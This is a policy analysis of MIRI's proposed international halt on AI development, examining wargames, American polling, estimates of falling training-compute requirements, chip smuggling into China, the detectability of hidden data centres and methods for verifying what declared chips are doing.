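In a wargame, people play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and a referee decides what follows from their choices. The AI Futures Project has run several on arrangements like MIRI's halt. One of its authors says that the arrangement often breaks down, though governments could do more to make leaving harder. This instability is one of the author's main reasons for preferring a shorter route to superintelligence.

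The remark omits how the breakdowns happened, which matters more than how often they did. If the player for China hid a data centre, the remedy is better detection. If a newly elected American president walked out, stricter exit terms might help. If a company in a third country caught up, the two powers had recruited too few other countries. Some breakdowns may also come from the referee's assumptions about how fast secret research advances or how likely inspectors are to notice it, which are inputs to the game just as the payoffs are inputs to Gan's model.

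The players also differ from heads of state. People who make time for an AI wargame usually have strong views on AI already, and a player who expects governments to cheat will probably play a government that cheats. The players don't risk losing an election or a war. A game played in an afternoon also poorly simulates a thirty-year halt, during which officials would build careers on running it and companies would find other ways to make money.

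Wargame results are also imprecise unless many games are played. Suppose a halt collapsed in six games out of ten. Even if every player behaved as a real leader would, the true rate of collapse could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A more useful experiment would have similar groups play both MIRI's halt and Plan A with the same referee. Plan A also depends on a US-Chinese deal, so if it failed just as often, the results would be an argument against any such deal and would give little reason to prefer either plan.

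Wargames are good for finding ways an agreement could fail that its drafters missed. A detailed account of one breakdown would be more useful to MIRI than a count of twenty breakdowns.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In the autumn of 2026, 64% of American adults told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a similar result from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in 2023. The table also includes polls described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

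| Poll | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance fast |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
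| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | Too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The two highest figures for caution come from questions that make caution sound sensible, since few people will tell a pollster that they prefer errors to getting something right. The Pew and AP-NORC questions are more neutral, and their shares for "too fast" are almost the same, although only Pew reported a "not sure" answer. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and only a slight majority said it was, but people can be surprised by the pace and still like it.

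The wording of a poll question matters most when the subject is China. In the Fox News poll, four in five voters chose care over staying ahead. In September 2026 CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults, and most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the same people wanted to slow AI down and that very few wanted to stop it altogether. Many Americans evidently want to slow AI down and still stay ahead of China, which a joint halt would not let them do.

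CBS did not ask about MIRI's halt, though. "Stopping AI" could suggest that ChatGPT would disappear, whereas MIRI's agreement would let people keep using it. Support for MIRI's halt might well be higher, but it might also fall once people heard about the drawbacks. A fair question would include that the halt could last decades, that Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres and that some medical advances might come later. None of the questions in the table includes drawbacks like these. Most people in the CBS poll expected AI to help with medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy.

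Support for slowing down may also be turning partisan. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, the shares were about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. The two pollsters use different methods, so the real change may be smaller. But Trump spent September rejecting calls to slow down, and some of his voters may have followed him. A partisan split would make it harder for supporters of a halt to win two thirds of the Senate.

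The polls show that an American politician could call for slower AI without defying the public, but they are much weaker evidence that the public would put up with a halt lasting decades. A clear majority has wanted AI to slow down since at least 2023, and the companies have kept building larger models.

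## Measurements of how fast the compute needed is falling

If developers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit stronger models every year. Governments could lower the limits to compensate. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try.

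### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper on models released between 2012 and 2023. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of weights, N, and the amount of training data, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treated better methods as enlarging both the model and the dataset by a steady percentage each year, and found the percentage that best fitted the published results. On their central estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the same research's finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the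 compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared small and large models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family in one way. They put whatever compute could not explain down to better methods. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Two of the families gave estimates of four and five, but the third gave 20, and with statistical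 error the range runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's own team. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how fast the training compute needed to reach various capability levels on an index of ten tests is falling. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of nearly 60 on an average using weights he chose himself.

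The individual trend lines show the compute needed falling by factors of about 2 to 30,000 a year, a range wide enough to raise doubts about the estimates. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released a model at the same level that had probably taken much less, but methods almost certainly didn't improve that much in a week. One critic argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them and got factors of 16 and 44 a year, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Scher's best guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

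Scher and the critic ended up disagreeing less than it had seemed. Both forecast the least compute a developer would need by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained a year earlier with about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher's forecast implied that the compute needed would fall by a factor of 20, and the critic's implied a factor of 13. To check which forecast was closer, someone would have to score the newer models on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

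Estimates published in 2026 still differ on how fast the compute needed is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of earlier work, estimates that it falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative 3-fold, although it cites the 6-fold estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the improvements developers share raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the entire period it covers, while the compute used for the leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

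### Why the estimates differ

Some of these figures measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so it misses the gains from later stages. Tadepalli focuses mainly on the cost of running a model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to three sources whose figures all imply that costs halve every six to eight months. But one measured pre-training, another measured the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

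Scher measured how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has already reached it, which he calls catch-up. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. Studies usually count only the compute spent on the small model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency.

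The catch-up rate shows how soon a small cluster could reproduce the models that exist when a halt begins. It is a poor guide to when one could produce a superintelligence, because there would be none to copy. The figure of 60 is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how fast small clusters would become dangerous, unless reproducing today's best models is dangerous enough. MIRI thinks those models may be close to some dangerous abilities.

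The estimates also rely on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI reports a criticism that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. The "Secret Sauce" paper suggests the assumption is badly wrong, because it finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If the better developers' methods leaked during a halt, the others could catch up without anyone doing new research.

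The source of the gains is also unclear. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's reviewer finds that hard to believe, given how similar the two designs are, and considers two explanations. One is that developers now use much better training data, including text written by other models. The other is that some improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16.

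If most progress comes from improvements that save more compute in larger training runs, MIRI's limits are safer than the headline rates suggest, because a cap on the size of runs would also cap the savings. Researchers would also struggle to find such improvements without large experiments. But the evidence that the savings grow with scale comes from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the sizes that matter here. Better data would be harder to control, because the agreement leaves existing models running and anyone with access to one can use it to write more training text.

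### When 16 chips would be enough

Sixteen H100s, the most the agreement allows outside a monitored site, could perform about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year if training used half of each chip's peak speed of about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second. The largest known training runs when MIRI published the agreement used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so training methods would have to become a thousand times as efficient before the small cluster could match them in a year. An unapproved run of this size would still break the agreement, which requires approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

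If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a thousandfold fall takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years. The last two columns assume that the research restrictions slow progress. If they halve it, for example, methods take two years to improve as much as they now do in one.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Source of the rate | Years with no research ban | Years if a ban removes half of progress | Years if a ban removes 90% |
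|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 6.3 | 13 | 63 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.9 | 7.7 | 39 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 3.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the chip limit would become ineffective within seven years if research continued, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Whether the rate is threefold or sixtyfold a year therefore matters less to the case for a research ban than to how strict the ban would have to be. To keep 16 chips from matching the 2025 frontier for 30 years, governments would have to hold progress to about 26% a year. They would have to prevent 79% of progress if the rate without a ban is threefold, 90% if it is tenfold, and 94% if it is sixtyfold.

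These dates are rough and may be too early for several reasons. A leading model may not fit in the memory of 16 chips, however efficient the arithmetic becomes, in which case developers would also have to shrink the model. They have had some success with this. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a much larger Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it, but it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run. Developers using a small cluster would also need good training data. And the calculation extends trends measured over a few years, or only two in Scher's case, to a thousandfold improvement that developers may not be able to achieve.

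The dates could also be too late for other reasons. Another invention as important as the transformer would bring them forward by almost two years at the threefold rate. A cheat could also link several small clusters. Twenty-four sites with 16 H100s each could together reach the Strict Threshold in about a month, instead of the two years that one site would need. A thousand such sites could match the largest 2025 runs in a year without any improvement in methods, though the chips would cost around $500 million. These estimates assume that the sites lose no time exchanging data over ordinary internet connections, which is unrealistic with 2025 methods. The agreement bans research on training across scattered sites because such research would reduce that loss.

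### What the research ban would have to do

Scher and colleagues accept most of this objection, and it is why they propose restricting research. They worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, because steady progress would at least give governments warning that the limits were becoming unsafe.

Restricting research is a reasonable response to the falling compute requirement, but it relies heavily on a ban that MIRI has not finished designing. In an online discussion of the agreement, one of the drafters admitted that the team did not have good answers about the details of the article on restricted research. Those details matter because a ban that halved progress would gain only a few years. If better data accounts for most of the gains, the ban would also have to cover people who collect, filter and write training material. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens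 of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, but the data business may employ many others.

The ban may be easier to enforce against the most valuable research. A method that must be tested on thousands of chips would be hard to develop in secret while inspectors watched every large data centre, but an idea that works on a single chip would be much harder to stop. The effect of the ban depends heavily on how much progress comes from each kind of research, which nobody has measured.

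### Whether the limits are too low or too high

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws cannot show where to set the training limits, because they predict how well a model will guess the next word, and nobody can reliably translate that into dangerous abilities. They also hold only if methods and data stay the same. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. It also gambles that illegal research will not lower the requirement to 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody monitors training.

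*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best ways to pick out models for further scrutiny. MIRI's proposed halt would rely on them more heavily. When regulators use a threshold only to decide which models to examine, a mistake leads to some wasted effort or a missed inspection. Under the halt, a threshold set too high could allow someone to build superintelligence.

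Some readers of the agreement thought its chip limit was much too strict. One calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to complete the largest training run at the time, and pointed out that runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. He suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need 50 years for the same run even if methods became ten times as efficient. A drafter replied that he should have assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic, which halves these times. The drafter thought they mainly disagreed about the ceiling on training compute, since MIRI wants to keep new models below 10^24 FLOP and the reader would allow anything up to the existing frontier.

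The reader's allowance for better methods was also small. At the threefold rate, developers would use up a tenfold improvement in about two years. But his proposal would reduce safety less than MIRI's reply implies. Without a research ban, raising the limit from 16 chips to 64 would bring forward the date in the worked example by only 15 months at the threefold rate and seven months at the tenfold rate. If a ban removed 90% of progress at the tenfold rate, the higher limit would bring the date forward by six years, from 30 years away to 24. A university laboratory might find 64 chips far more useful than 16, so negotiators could reasonably give up some of that time in exchange.

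Another reader made the opposite objection, that somebody might be able to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 28 hours. If he is right, no limit on the number of chips would work, whether 16 or 64. MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the training limits. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips.

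The limits also loosen while governments wait to adopt them. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented then, and MIRI imagined it taking effect one to two years later. One year has now passed. At the threefold rate, a training run at the Strict Threshold can match roughly what a run of 3×10^24 FLOP achieved in late 2025, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the tenfold rate, it can match a run of 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators could restore the original margin by lowering the threshold, but that would make more of the industry's existing work illegal.

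### Models that improve without more training

The agreement mainly restricts training, but developers can also improve an existing model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. OpenAI's o-series, the first well-known "reasoning" models, combined this with extra training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the improvement from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues recognise this trend as an early sign that limits on training compute might stop working.

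MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers part of the problem. But Epoch AI also cites a 2023 study in which individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. A developer could use one that needs little compute to push a leading model beyond the existing frontier. The whitelist would prevent this at monitored sites if the technique was new. If the technique was already known when the halt began, the division that keeps the whitelist would have to decide whether to ban it.

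AI systems that do AI research would be the more serious problem, because the agreement would then have to control inference too. The ban on research depends on few people being able to break it. A data centre running thousands of automated researchers would remove that limit, and under the existing text its owners could say they were only using a permitted model.

AI companies reported in 2026 that they were moving in this direction. Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated each one. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Tadepalli notes that Anthropic did not publish the list of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*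 (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set its priorities.

Neither company claims to have automated AI research as a whole, and both have commercial reasons to make their systems sound capable. But even if the true figures are half as high, governments that adopted the agreement now could not safely assume, as its drafters did in 2025, that existing models would do little to advance research. From the first day, they would probably need rules on running models. MIRI judged its text sufficient for the AI systems of 2025, and it is doubtful that it would be sufficient today.

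How fast automated research could erode the limits depends on whether its advances would speed up further research. Tadepalli models AI research with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, which resembles a halt in one respect. In his model, progress can accelerate only if AI takes over human tasks fast enough that the remaining ones don't become a bottleneck, and if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the work that AI can do on the same chips. His central estimate is that each doubling of effort multiplies that work by 2.1, just above the required 2. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Lasting acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

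Tadepalli's simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. A halt would restrict both, so self-sustaining acceleration is less likely under a well-enforced halt than the simulations suggest. Epoch AI's reviewer also expects compute shortages to hold research back, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make methods 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At that rate, 16 chips could match the largest training runs of 2025 after about seven months.

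## Chip smuggling, hidden data centres and the means of finding them

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. If that many chips ran in one place at half their theoretical speed, they would pass the agreement's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and match the largest training runs of 2025 in about nine days.

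The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. Reselling them is legal inside China, so their owners have had little reason to hide them from Chinese officials. Critics of MIRI's halt can still fairly ask why a worldwide ban would be harder to evade than the export controls the United States has enforced since 2022.

### The black market under present controls

Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. The first estimate, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, starts from the nearly 300,000 alleged in indictments and press investigations and adjusts for false claims, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. The combined 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI guesses is about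 a quarter but allows to be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

On these estimates, the trade tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to more powerful models. Other researchers reach similar figures from less evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

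Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged volume. In one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that its data centres seemed to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported, which does not prove that the missing chips went to China. Most of the allegations Epoch AI counted have yet to be proved in court.

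Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would keep growing, because the authorities had recently broken up several large operations and the United States had loosened its export controls again, at least on paper.

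### Whether a halt would enlarge the trade

Tighter rules can make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the United States lifted the restriction. Under MIRI's halt, anyone who wanted more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site would have no legal supplier. Smuggled chips already sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and an even higher price would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

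However, today's smugglers draw on a large legal trade. Chip makers sell to companies in many countries, and a buyer can resell the chips without the seller seeing. Under the agreement, every new chip would go from the factory to a monitored site, so a missing one would be easier to notice. China would also be a party, and its police would have a duty to suppress a trade that Chinese law now permits.

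The existing record cannot show which effect would be larger, because most people can now buy the chips freely. The riskiest period would probably be just before the halt, while governments were negotiating and owners could still move chips legally. The AI Futures Project's Plan A faces the same problem. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so those shares would have been between 22,000 and 310,000 H100-equivalents.

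### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would start their search with the manufacturers' records of who bought the chips. Scher and colleagues would also require owners to report their chips, so officials could compare the two lists for discrepancies, much as Epoch AI compared the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures. Most chips should be easy to register, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

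The rest would take more work. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to combine power-use records, public information, spying, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections. In his 2025 talk, Scher hoped that most companies would obey a law requiring them to report their chips, and that employees would expose those that didn't. He admitted that it would be hard for one country to check whether another's police had collected the chips. The draft he presented set the limit for unmonitored clusters at eight H100s. The published agreement raised it to 16, which leaves fewer small owners to find.

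Nobody outside government knows where all the AI chips are. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's public database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the database mainly lists large sites that opened in 2024 or later. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power.

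Chips whose owner is unknown are more worrying than chips whose location is unpublished. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory used Epoch AI's figures to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million had Chinese owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or had no identifiable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of these too. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

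### How large a secret site could be

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that regulators should watch computing power because data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scher estimates that an H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them therefore needs as much as a town. This advantage disappears as sites get smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with how long each site would need for a forbidden run, using the same assumptions about chip speed as before.

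| H100-equivalents at the site | How visible it is from outside | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Time to match the largest 2025 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites can find it; hiding it is difficult but possible | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable, unless someone hides it deliberately | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 16 years |
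| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside | 4 months | 160 years |

The boundary at about 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts, comes largely from one test. Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do much better than a program that uses public images. They may also do worse against a government that is trying to hide a site, since nobody was hiding the sites in the test.

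Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but that large training runs now need too much hands-on maintenance for this to be attractive. It describes a disguised building on land as a more practical way to hide a data centre. Electricity is another obstacle, but perhaps not a decisive one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue by Scher and his MIRI colleague Lisa Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors produce that much.

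None of these studies gives a tested probability that investigators would find a secret site, but an invented example shows what the probability depends on. Suppose satellites, informants and power records each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a site in a given year. Together they would have a 78% chance. A site with 10,000 chips would need 19 months to match the largest 2025 runs, and its chance of exposure over that time would be 91%. With 100,000 chips, the work would take two months and the chance would be only 22%. The real difference between these chances should be smaller, because the larger site would be more conspicuous and investigators could also find it during construction. Even so, the example shows why it matters to find a large site before it starts running.

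The table also shows that the chance of finding a hidden site depends on how much computation a dangerous run requires. If it requires as much as the largest runs of 2025, the site would need thousands of chips and would be at some risk of exposure. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, 100 chips could do it in four months, and satellites would be useless for finding them. As training methods improve, dangerous runs will become possible at the smaller sites lower in the table, which nobody knows how to find.

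Critics add that a secret project could start from a capable model whose weights are already public instead of training one from scratch. A hundred hidden H100s could reach the agreement's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 12 days. Having a separate limit on post-training helps only where inspectors can see the chips. Against a hidden cluster, MIRI's proposal has to rely on the research ban to keep better methods from the project, and on the halt starting before published models become much more capable.

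Many small sites could in principle work together as a large one. To prevent this, MIRI's drafters set the dividing line at a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. This is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home internet connection. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of the frontier's scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world. That makes a secret network of household devices implausible, but the estimate does not cover small sites with AI chips.

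### Why the number of hidden chips matters more than the share

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of the world's chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% would have been about 330,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. MIRI is concerned with the absolute number because a training run becomes dangerous at some amount of computation, however many chips the rest of the world has.

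The AI Futures Project has reason to care more about a secret project's share of all chips than about the number it holds. Under Plan A, monitored projects continue and need to stay ahead of any secret one. A secret project can copy their methods more easily than it can match their chips, so Plan A deliberately lets the monitored stock of chips grow and restricts improvements in method. Its supporting research gives a median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That would be a small fraction of the chips monitored projects would hold by then. Under MIRI's halt, no monitored project would be staying ahead of the secret one, and 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the largest training run of 2025 in four days.

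This is also why MIRI wants governments to act soon. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, three times as much as smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold a year and governments kept missing 1.5% of it, the number of untracked H100-equivalents would rise from 330,000 to about 2 million in two years.

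The calculation assumes that the untracked share of chips stays the same. That share might fall, because a few cloud companies are buying most of the new chips and putting them in huge buildings that are easy to see. But it would have to fall by 60% each year to keep the number of untracked chips from rising.

### New chips and China's factories

Once the agreement was in force, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its monitored site. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and lithography, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips feasible today. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could stop production there. A secret factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. Thieves could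 still take chips in transit, and a small theft matters more as the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run falls.

China's own chip production is the most likely way around this system, because a government that wanted to cheat would control both the factories and the police. Those factories currently make relatively little. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could stay near 1% through 2028 if Huawei had to use only Chinese-made memory. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a separate estimate that Huawei's output is 1–2% of America's.

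Such small shares are less reassuring if the goal is to stop anyone building superintelligence than if it is for America to win a race. The estimate Feith cites puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each considerably more powerful than an H100. If officials hid even a tenth of a year's production, they could equip a site to pass the Strict Threshold within about a day. Huawei already runs large clusters on its own chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

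MIRI would put inspectors in Chinese factories as well as foreign ones, and a government would find it harder to hide production from them than to hide a few finished chips. Because China needs imported memory to make the chips, other countries could also compare memory shipments with the number of chips it declared. This check will weaken as Chinese firms learn to make more of their own memory, which Epoch AI expects to happen by 2030. Scher and colleagues cite loosening supply-chain bottlenecks as another reason not to wait.

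### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once governments have found the chips, they still have to make sure that no one at a monitored site trains a forbidden model while claiming to answer customers' questions. The methods range from ordinary inspection to chips that would report their own activity.

| Method | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Stops all work until inspectors are satisfied | Exists |
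| Inspectors and cameras on site | Show who enters, which chips are there and how staff have connected them | Exist in other industries |
| Power readings | Give clues to the kind of work the chips are doing | Meters exist; the analysis is at the research stage |
| Slower connections between servers | Make large training runs inefficient | Prototypes; disputed |
| Recording traffic into and out of the site | Lets auditors check later what the chips received and produced | Designed |
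| Rerunning samples of declared work | Exposes false records of what the chips did | Proposed |
| Signed reports from the chip | Prove which software it is running | Parts exist; no complete system |
| Limits or licences built into the chip | Prevent forbidden work without an inspector | Proposed |

AI Frontiers argues that on-site inspectors and other simple checks are enough, so a slowdown is "already technically possible" and lacks only political support. This is plausible if the two governments will accept foreign inspectors with broad access to their leading laboratories. Much of the more elaborate research is meant for governments that won't accept them for fear of exposing trade and military secrets.

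Slow connections are cheap, but estimates of how well they work conflict. Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, calculates in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* that limiting the traffic in a data centre would force a cheat to use at least 350 times as many chips to train a model ten times the size of today's largest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, needs little communication between servers. Both could be right because they consider different kinds of training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so slow connections look inadequate on their own.

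A more thorough proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), would record all the data that enters or leaves the site. Devices on the cables compute a short code, called a hash, from the data that passes. An auditor can later ask for the original data and check that it produces the same code, so the owner cannot alter the record afterwards. To keep the data private, the check takes place in a separate facility that both sides trust. The recording devices must intercept nearly all communication with the chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys ways of sealing a building so that an owner who sent data out by another route would run a high risk of getting caught.

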